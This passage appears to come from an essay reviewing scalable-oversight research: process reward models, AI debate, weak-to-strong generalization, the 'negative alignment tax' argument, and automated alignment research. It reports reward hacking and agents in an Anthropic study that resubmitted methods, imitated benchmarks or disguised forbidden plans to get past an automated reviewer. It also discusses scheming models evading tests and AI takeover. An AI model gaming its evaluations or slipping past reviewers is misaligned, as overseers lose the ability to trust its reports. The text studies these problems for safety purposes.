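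*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested the method at OpenAI on competition maths. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people marked each line as good, bad or neutral. In one solution, the model lets x be the numerator of a fraction and correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14. If the next line said x = 7 instead of x = 14, the labeller would mark it as bad and stop there. The researchers collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions that their latest reward model had rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the reward model must have missed a mistake in each.

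The process reward model learned from these labels to predict whether each step is correct. Its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of the ten falls to 10%, the score drops to about 8%.

For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome reward model on whether final answers were right. GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The process reward model's pick was right for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. On more than 200 questions from recent maths, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority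 vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both, with the large process reward model replacing the human labellers. Process supervision again did clearly better. Lightman and colleagues think this is because it shows where a solution went wrong. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so a model learns little from a label that only marks the answer as wrong.

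An earlier study of primary-school maths found that the two methods reached similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues suggest that it used too few step labels to show the difference.

All of the gain came from choosing among finished solutions. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train GPT-4 to write better ones, though they call this a natural next step. The labellers also knew the correct final answer to each problem. The experiment therefore shows that people can find mistakes in reasoning when they know the correct answer, which they won't know when they supervise a system on problems they can't solve.

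### What happened when DeepSeek tried it

DeepSeek took that next step while developing R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
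3. A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and helped guide a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. This fits OpenAI's results, because OpenAI had tested the models only on ranking finished answers. DeepSeek had similar trouble with tree search like AlphaGo's, which also needs a model that can judge unfinished work.

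DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using automatic checks on its final answers, with no reward for good intermediate steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. One of the largest recent gains in reasoning therefore did not require process supervision. DeepSeek also tried process supervision without success, but cautions that this doesn't prove the method can't work. A company with better step labels might have got more out of it.

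DeepSeek still used learned reward models for requests that no program can check. It added the preference-based ones only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer seemed to encourage reward hacking.

Researchers are still working on ways to reward individual steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, object that outcome rewards give no credit for the correct steps in a solution that later goes wrong, but they acknowledge that process reward models' scores are often noisy. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that these models make learning more efficient, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the process reward model with automatic checks on each step, which are harder to exploit but only work for steps that a program can check.

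For safety, it matters more whether a reward model can judge work harder than anything its labellers graded. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* reports that a reward model trained on the easier problems in a standard maths collection could usefully score solutions to the harder ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), however, cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in the two collections most often used for training. Language models asked to criticise each step did better. Perhaps step grading generalises only slightly beyond the difficulty of its training problems, and written criticism generalises further.

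### Two debaters and a judge

A judge may find a subtle mistake much more easily if someone points it out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on this basis. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each attacks the other's case, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one, the judge can supervise systems that know much more than the judge.

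Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. For each question, one debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A separate tool checked their quotations against the story, so the judge knew which were real.

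The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions the model. Half the time this model had to defend the wrong answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate made human judges almost as accurate as they would probably have been if they had read the story. It didn't make the debaters better at understanding stories. A company that only wanted right answers would do better to let the model judge read the story itself. Debate could still make models more capable if developers trained them on the judges' verdicts, but Khan and colleagues didn't do this.

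They did make the debaters more persuasive, by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the one most likely to convince the judge. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess. If a debater's rating is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the chance that it wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Each debater has one rating for defending the right answer and another for defending the wrong one. When two copies of the same model debate, the gap between those ratings determines how often the judge gets the answer right. A gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Khan and colleagues found that the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate, because the extra skill helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer.

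This is probably the best evidence from these methods that oversight could keep working as models improve. It also points to a risk with ordinary chatbots, which resemble consultants more than debaters. A company could deploy the more persuasive model without an opponent, and users would then get worse advice from a model that is better at convincing them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, although its experiments weren't debates. Language models talked with people and argued for true or false claims. When people started out unsure, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, and it might help even less as models become more persuasive. Starting out confident didn't protect people much either, since 45% of the answers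 they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A good opponent might fix this, but debate would then depend heavily on the opponent noticing the lie and explaining it well.

The stories also made the judge's task easier. The debaters knew more than the judge but weren't necessarily better at reasoning, and a quotation could often settle the dispute. If a debater relies on a mathematical argument that the judge can't follow, there may be nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may outdo their supervisors in ways other than knowing more facts.

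### A strong student with a weak teacher

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor who stays weak. A model that can write complicated code may already be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. People would then only need to get the model to use this ability, even if some of their labels were wrong.

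Nobody had a superhuman model to test this on, so the OpenAI researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could possibly do. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S the student's and C the student's with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is

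(S − W) / (C − W)

If the teacher gets 60% right, a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels gets 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copies all of the teacher's mistakes recovers none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and its teacher, a model at the level of GPT-2. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher, raised the share recovered to nearly 80%, roughly the performance of GPT-3.5. This change made little difference, or did harm, when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student.

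On chess puzzles, a very weak teacher was almost useless to a strong student. Using models of intermediate size between them, each teaching the next, improved results, much as IDA moves forward in small steps. This method gave only small gains on language tasks and none in predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

That third task is the closest to real alignment work, because RLHF uses such predictions to train models. It also gave the worst results. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Training them first to imitate the answers in the data, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

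Any gain in capability here comes from drawing out what the student could already do. A company with correct labels doesn't need a weak teacher, so the method would be valuable where no one can supply them, which includes much of the work companies would most like to hand over to AI. It would also work for bad purposes, since a weak teacher could label promising steps towards a weapon as easily as honest answers.

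Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes exactly. In the experiments, larger students copied their teacher's mistakes less than smaller ones did. But the students had not been trained specifically to predict small models before they saw the teacher's labels, whereas a future model may have had plenty of training in predicting people. Second, the students' training data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. There would be no such examples of superhuman skills, and they might be harder to draw out.

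*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The paper also identifies the weak model as one of the main limits on the result. The teacher has to handle new examples well and be well calibrated, and people who supervise a system far beyond their understanding may fail at both. Too much training on the teacher's labels also makes the student copy its mistakes.

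### The case for a negative alignment tax

Companies under competitive pressure may need laws or agreements before they will use a safer method that makes their models worse. If the method makes their models better, they will use it for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes this argument and says that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", at least in maths, meaning that it also improves performance. On recent exam questions, accuracy was about nine percentage points higher with process supervision than with outcome supervision. That comparison leaves out the cost of 800,000 human labels.

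According to this argument, people will adopt the safe method because it also makes AI more capable. The critic who objected to IDA in 2018 saw that same gain in capability as a reason to avoid the research. Christiano had hoped for a safe method that was nearly as efficient as its rivals, and one that was more efficient, with a negative alignment tax, would be better still.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* applies the argument to alignment research in general. It describes a hypothetical technique, invented for safety, that improves models so much that even greedy companies have to build it in, and gives RLHF as an existing but imperfect example. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a list of project ideas, makes a similar pitch to people who work on capabilities. Its topics include process supervision, debate and weak teachers.

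Many alignment researchers seem open to work that also advances capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. A commenter pointed out that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, so someone could reject the first statement and still be very wary of research like IDA.

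### Keeping the gain and dropping the safety

The main objection is that companies can adopt the useful part of a method without the safe part. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent could check only whether the action will work, or also whether it is ethical. The ethics check slows the agent slightly, even though the procedure as a whole makes it better. RLHF has the same problem, because a company could tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm.

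The post replies that some techniques by their nature improve both safety and capability, and that researchers should look for those. Process supervision seemed a good candidate in 2023, because human approval of each step was supposed to make the reasoning both safer and more accurate. But researchers later found ways to label steps automatically, and some now grade an AI agent's steps by how the task turns out. Under that approach, the accountant's step of hiding the loss would get a good grade if it tended to raise profits. The model still gets feedback on each step, but the feedback no longer depends on a person's approval.

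*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the step labels. A model thinks through a solution and predicts whether the final answer is right, and training rewards only that prediction. The model still gets better at checking individual steps. This could help safety by making checking much cheaper. But the method works when correct steps decide whether the answer is right, whereas the hidden loss is dangerous because it leads to the result the company wanted.

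Another commenter argued that alignment spending that improves a company's models a little is still a tax if the company could improve them more cheaply in some other way. DeepSeek's experience fits this argument. Process supervision beat outcome supervision at picking solutions in 2023, but by 2025 DeepSeek found that it gained more by using its computing power for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. If other companies made the same calculation, the tax on process supervision in maths may have changed from negative to positive within two years. OpenAI's public documents on o1 didn't reveal whether it had used process supervision.

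Even a lasting negative tax might not make the future safer. If a method brings a dangerous system and a safe one forward by the same amount, companies will adopt it because it improves their products, but whichever system was going to arrive first will still arrive first. The post accepts this point and favours only techniques that also draw developers away from more dangerous approaches.

A method that raises accuracy today also may not help people supervise later models. In a discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reader of OpenAI's announcement complained that the experiments were about capability and were relevant to safety only by analogy. This is largely true of the maths results, but less true of the debate experiment, which measured how well a judge could supervise a better-informed model, and of the work with weak teachers, which included a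 task where the method mostly failed.

Better tests would put the supervisor in a more realistic position. Researchers could repeat the step-grading experiment with labellers who don't know the answers and can't solve the problems. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those from using small models as supervisors. They also want to know whether a reward model trained by a weak supervisor still works once another model is trained to get high scores from it. DeepSeek's experience suggests that this test will be hard to pass.

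## Making AI better at alignment research

People still have to invent, test and improve methods such as debate and weak-to-strong training. OpenAI hoped to hand much of that work to AI. In 2022 it published a plan to use RLHF and related methods to build assistants that are better than people at alignment research. These would help align stronger assistants, which would help align their successors. Jan Leike defended the plan in an essay soon afterwards, and he and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, restated it in 2023.

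Under this plan, people only need to align a system that is slightly better than they are at one job, rather than find a solution that works for arbitrarily intelligent AI. OpenAI expected this to be easier, partly because the system could be fairly narrow and partly because checking research is usually easier than doing it. But it admitted that even the least capable model that could help might be too dangerous to use if it wasn't properly aligned.

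Alignment research isn't a very narrow job, though. Researchers read papers, notice what others missed, write code, train models, interpret the results and decide what to try next. People who want to make models more capable do the same things with a different goal. Leike hoped that some skills would still help alignment more than capabilities, because alignment's basic concepts aren't settled yet.

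By 2026 researchers at Anthropic were trying out parts of the plan. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. They also say that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to work on them.

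### Who would get the assistants

A critic of OpenAI's plan soon pointed out that the company employed about 130 researchers, with about 100 working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. If assistants triple everyone's output, OpenAI has the equivalent of 300 capabilities researchers and 90 alignment researchers. The ratio stays the same, but the next generation of models arrives sooner, and people have less time for work the assistants can't speed up, such as passing laws.

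A company could reserve its assistants for alignment, but the critic found nothing in the plan about when OpenAI would slow its other research. Competition makes such restraint difficult, because a less careful rival may use its own assistants to overtake. Restraint can also fail when researchers mean well. A researcher whose assistant doubles the speed of alignment work may think that a slightly larger model would multiply it by ten, and build that model for the sake of safety. Assistants that can do alignment research could probably also help cure diseases, which would increase the pressure to build better assistants.

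The objection is about how companies would divide the assistants' time, not whether the assistants would be good at alignment research, and a company could answer it with binding commitments. The 2026 disputes concern a more difficult possibility, that people could choose which skills AI acquires first.

### Weak AI with good judgement

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss how people could defer to AI, which means letting it take over nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including designing the next models and deciding strategy. They would much prefer more time for safety work and say that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky, but they think it is probably the best option if nobody can get that time.

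They want people to defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AI is easier to oversee, less able to seize power and less likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). It would also be fast enough, since an AI no cleverer than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as they do.

AI may become very good at programming long before it is good at the other skills alignment research requires, such as thinking clearly about confusing concepts, anticipating safety problems and making strategic decisions without quick feedback. If those skills come late, people will have to wait for a system that is much more dangerous in other ways before they can automate safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to be able to fully automate safety work earlier, relative to more dangerous milestones.

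They would rather not bring the dangerous milestones forward at all, but accept that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They are more wary of making AI more useful in general, which would clearly speed up AI progress, but think it could make sense late in the transition if there is no other good way to remove a bottleneck.

Greenblatt and Stastny's hopes for what happens next rely on Christiano's basin of attraction, extended so that each AI improves its successors' wisdom as well as their corrigibility. People would keep control of long-run decisions about values. Greenblatt and Stastny don't know how much extra work these improvements would take. It could be negligible, or ten times as much effort as raising capabilities. They tentatively put the AI's chance of managing the risks above 90% if it has a good start and about a month's lead over other dangers.

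That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because it assumes the good start, and most of the post sets scheming aside as a separate problem. They also acknowledge that AI capable enough for deference might already be extremely powerful. For example, the job may require learning from experience as efficiently as a top human expert. An AI that learned this efficiently could also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman. They guess that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident.

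Another advocate of an early handoff has roughly estimated how fast the work would have to go. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a rival that is about to set off very rapid AI self-improvement, and safely building AI strong enough to deal with this takes 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. The company then has to work 100 to 500 times faster than normal, which it can't do if the AI must wait for people to understand each step. The 25 to 125 years are a guess, but even a much smaller figure would be too much for human researchers to get through in three months.

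### An AI that advises a pause

Wei Dai, who disagreed with Christiano about progress in moral philosophy, had hoped to make AI better at philosophy so that it could guide people through the arrival of more powerful AI. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he says this may be too hard and suggests improving its grasp of strategy instead. An AI that understood strategy well enough might recognize that improving itself rapidly is too dangerous, because it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage the results. It could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

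Like philosophy, strategy gets little feedback from the world, and people have to judge the answers. But Dai thinks it is clearer what a good strategist should achieve, and developers can build on smaller-scale planning, which is easier to train.

He doesn't want the AI to simply refuse capability research, because a company would see that as disobedience and could probably train it away. An AI that persuades and advises people is harder to object to, at least if they asked for its advice.

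Dai warns that the approach could backfire if the AI isn't already aligned, because better strategy would help it take over. His proposal is for someone who trusts AI near human level but doubts that anyone can align the AI that comes after it. Those circumstances are fairly narrow, and developers might not know whether they were in them.

Readers raised other doubts. One pointed out that many people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate the world. The reader said AI will eventually have that power, and so expected that an AI that succeeded in stopping self-improvement would mostly do so by taking over. The same reader worried that companies might train AI to underestimate the risks. Others expected AI to get better at strategy anyway as its general abilities improve, in which case deliberate work on strategy would add little. Another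 suggested building tools that help groups of people plan, which might give some of the benefit without creating an AI that is a better strategist than its operators.

### The case against speeding up these skills

In 2026 another critic argued against all proposals of this kind. AI is currently bad at messy conceptual thinking, forms unreliable beliefs and struggles with tasks that have no right answer to check. These faults hold back AI research in general as well as alignment research, so fixing them might bring self-improving AI closer for everyone.

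The critic also doubts that training a model in one narrow skill would improve only that skill. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated maths tests. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, led towards the reasoning models that companies now sell. A method that gets good philosophy from a model might also get good judgement about which experiments to run.

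These examples show that a skill can spread, but not that it always does. If reasoning ability spread freely, models trained on maths and programming should already be excellent at philosophy. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that judgement may lag behind. Still, their proposal depends on a skill spreading from problems where people can recognise good judgement to safety problems where they can't. It would be surprising if that skill didn't also spread to capability research. The critic would reconsider if someone showed that a language model could gain a narrow skill by a method with no broader use.

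Faster progress would also leave people less time to campaign for a pause, raise money for new alignment research or develop ways to verify agreements about computing power. Help from AI wouldn't necessarily make up for this. Companies will have the best models and the most computing power, so they may get more help arguing against a pause than campaigners get arguing for one.

The critic's last argument is that extra effort should go into making models trustworthy. To hand over conceptual alignment research, people need AI that is good at it and that they can trust to do it honestly. The critic expects the research skills to come with scale, or because companies want them anyway, but current models still flatter their users and sometimes deceive them.

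Greenblatt and Stastny agree that AI needs both qualities but make nearly the opposite prediction about companies. They expect companies to work hard on making models follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks, and to succeed, because customers will pay for it. They think conceptual skill and good judgement are more likely to fall behind. Both sides want to work on the quality that companies will neglect, but they disagree about which one that is.

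Both sides could be partly right. Companies have every reason to stop a model from obviously ignoring its instructions, but much less reason to ensure it is honest about a question nobody can check for ten years. They also want models that choose good experiments, but may not care much whether those models can judge an argument about corrigibility. If so, the neglected work includes making models both more trustworthy and more skilled, but there is less of it than either side suggests.

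The critic thinks accelerating these skills takes an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but isn't certain it would do net harm. The critic also accepts that alignment research can have the same side effects, and gives RLHF as the standard example.

### Tractable for safety, negligible for capabilities

The critic accuses some supporters of contradicting themselves. These supporters say that improving conceptual reasoning is tractable and that companies are neglecting it. When asked whether this work would also speed up capabilities, they answer that a small project can't advance the frontier, because companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. These claims conflict if conceptual reasoning helps both alignment and capabilities research, because any easy improvement that everyone overlooked would then help capabilities too.

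The accusation is fair, but supporters can give a better answer. Companies may have overlooked the skill because it is hard to test and hard to sell, and it may matter much more to alignment research than to capability research. A project to improve it could then help alignment research a lot and capability research only a little. To defend this answer, supporters have to say how much each kind of research depends on the skill, and the size of the industry is almost no evidence of that.

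Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why the dependence matters. If a task takes up a share p of all research time, and AI makes that task s times as fast, the research as a whole takes this fraction of the time it took before:

(1 − p) + p/s

Suppose judgement takes up 60% of the time in alignment research, and a project makes judgement twice as fast. Alignment research then takes 70% as long, so a safeguard that was 30 months away arrives in 21. The project also speeds up judgement in capability research, which was 24 months away from producing a dangerous system. If judgement takes up 10% of the time in capability research, the dangerous system arrives in 22.8 months, after the safeguard. If it takes up 40%, the system arrives in 19.2 months, before the safeguard. The two arrive together if the share is 25%.

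Even in the good case, people who can't use the new skill lose about five weeks. A treaty verification system that needed 23 months would have been ready in time but now comes too late. That loss may be acceptable if the safeguard works. Research whose steps must be done one after another loses the same amount of time.

These percentages are invented, and supporters and critics are both guessing at the real ones. Supporters get some help from *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research contains more "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success, than capability research does. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by putting it in charge of something important, so they have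 to draw conclusions from indirect tests. If they are right, judgement probably does take up a larger share of alignment research, but their argument doesn't show whether the share of capability research is nearer 10% or 40%.

### Anthropic's test on ten failures

Some alignment failures do have benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, covers ten such failures. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to train a small open model to behave better. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

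The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of Claude or any other stronger model, and they couldn't train on the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gets 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average. If it leaves one benchmark no better than before, its combined score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by solving only the easiest version of a problem.

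| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when someone disguises the request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
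| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident about what it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly reduced the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents had only one benchmark to improve results on, their methods didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

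The researchers toned down their claims in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The title drops "reliably", and the summary says the methods "largely" preserved the models' general abilities. Adding "largely" is sensible, because the check rejected a method only if the drop in ability was statistically clear. A method could pass despite a small loss, or a large loss in an ability the researchers didn't test, such as programming.

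### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities.

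The people had up to eight hours to write down one idea, and they couldn't test and revise it. The agents could test and revise theirs, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But that compares the agents' best attempts with typical human ones. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

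The total costs are similar, although the hourly rates are far apart. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost up to $960, not counting the chips they trained on, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Anthropic's agents searched through more than a hundred ideas for a bit less than the cost of one idea from a person.

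In another experiment, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 began with whatever the agents chose. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that current agents don't need a person to tell them where to start on problems like these. But they still relied heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences, mostly with Direct Preference Optimization. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the sycophancy score from about 29% to 21%, though the researchers tried this only once. So far, the agents seem to work hard at applying existing ideas more than they invent new ones.

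### A weaker model that trains a stronger one

OpenAI's plan depends on AI that can align its successors, and Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, scored 72%.

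This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet was directly optimizing the score that the researchers reported, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many other kinds of behaviour. The early model had already learned from some alignment data. The gap in ability between the two models was also small, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method would work across many generations.

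The fixes probably add little to capabilities, because the researchers kept only methods that left general abilities roughly unchanged. Some would make a product more attractive, since customers prefer a model that invents fewer facts. The system that found the fixes is more clearly dual-use, because it searches for training methods that raise a score, and that score doesn't have to measure safety. Anthropic has released the code so that others can align their own models, but they could also replace the safety benchmarks with programming tests. AI companies can already build such systems, so the release may not speed them up much, but the system is a clear example of the overlap the critic describes.

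### Mistakes that people wouldn't notice

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Only resubmitting ever produced scores near the top of the rankings. The monitor that caught the cheating could read the agents' reasoning, where they often said what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open.

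Bowkis and colleagues also worry that automated alignment research could contain mistakes that people miss, even if no agent schemes. The final product of this research is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe, which people can't check directly. Training agents to win people's approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

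Combining evidence from several tests can also lead to overconfidence. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If all three share the same flaw, the chance is one in ten. Agents with the same training are likely to share flaws, so a company that treats their results as independent could underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred, even if each result is correct.

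Most sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and eventually found out that it didn't. Capability researchers can usually recover from a mistake too, and revenue eventually shows whether they succeeded. But there might not be time to correct an error about whether a very powerful AI is safe.

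Some alignment research is more like ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. The ten failures belong in this group. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because they could use benchmarks to test whether a fix worked, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities as the problems get harder. Their agents could try so many ideas because each needed half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

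Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do the fuzzy tasks reliably, either by teaching them on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over or by improving human oversight. Like Greenblatt and Stastny, they want AI with better judgement in areas where people can't easily check it. But they also strengthen the critic's point about trust, because people who can't tell whether an agent's judgement has improved may hand over the research too early.

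### Counting the research that AI does

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. Answering this requires measuring how much models help with each kind of work.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents be considered to do most of a company's research and engineering once losing them would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. To anticipate this point, they suggest that companies track how much code agents write, how long a task agents can complete, and how helpful the staff find them. They also advise companies not to let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

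None of these measures shows what the research is for, so a company could cross the threshold with all its agents working on capabilities. To test whether the critic of OpenAI's plan was right, we would need companies to report how much of their agents' work goes into alignment and how much computing power that work uses. Even then, the figures would miss some of the overlap, because an agent that learns to run experiments for the alignment team can run them for other teams too.

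## Methods for weighing safety value against capability gain

An AI agent that runs experiments for both an alignment team and a product team affects both safety and capabilities. So does most of the research described so far. To judge this research, people have to weigh the two effects against each other, and they disagree about how to do this.

### The ratio view

One proposal gives each technique two numbers, one for how much it hastens powerful AI and one for how much it improves the chance that powerful AI goes well. Dual-useness is then a ratio rather than a yes-or-no property. On this view, RLHF is both alignment and capabilities research, so there is no point in arguing about which it really is. Its proposer thinks RLHF scores badly because it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot, but much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from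 killing everyone.

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain give an early formal method for weighing safety value against capability gain. FAI stands for friendly AI, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can. They suppose that the world needs a certain amount of research to make AI friendly and a certain amount to build AGI at all, and that the outcome depends on which total it reaches first. They estimate how much AGI knowledge a project can produce for each unit of safety knowledge before it does net harm.

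That limit depends on how fast everyone else is working. Suppose safety needs 100 more units of research and the field produces 5 a year, so safety is 20 years away. Dangerous AI needs 900 units and the field produces 50 a year, so it is 18 years away. A new project then contributes 15 units to safety and 30 to capabilities. Safety now arrives after 17 years and dangerous AI after 17.4, so the project has put them in the right order even though it added twice as much to capabilities. In general, a project that adds f units to safety and g to capabilities improves the order if

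f / g > a / b

where a and b are the amounts that everyone else adds to safety and capabilities each year. In this example, a project could add up to ten units of capability for each unit of safety. The common test of whether research advances safety more than capabilities therefore has no special status, and in practice nobody has a unit that measures both.

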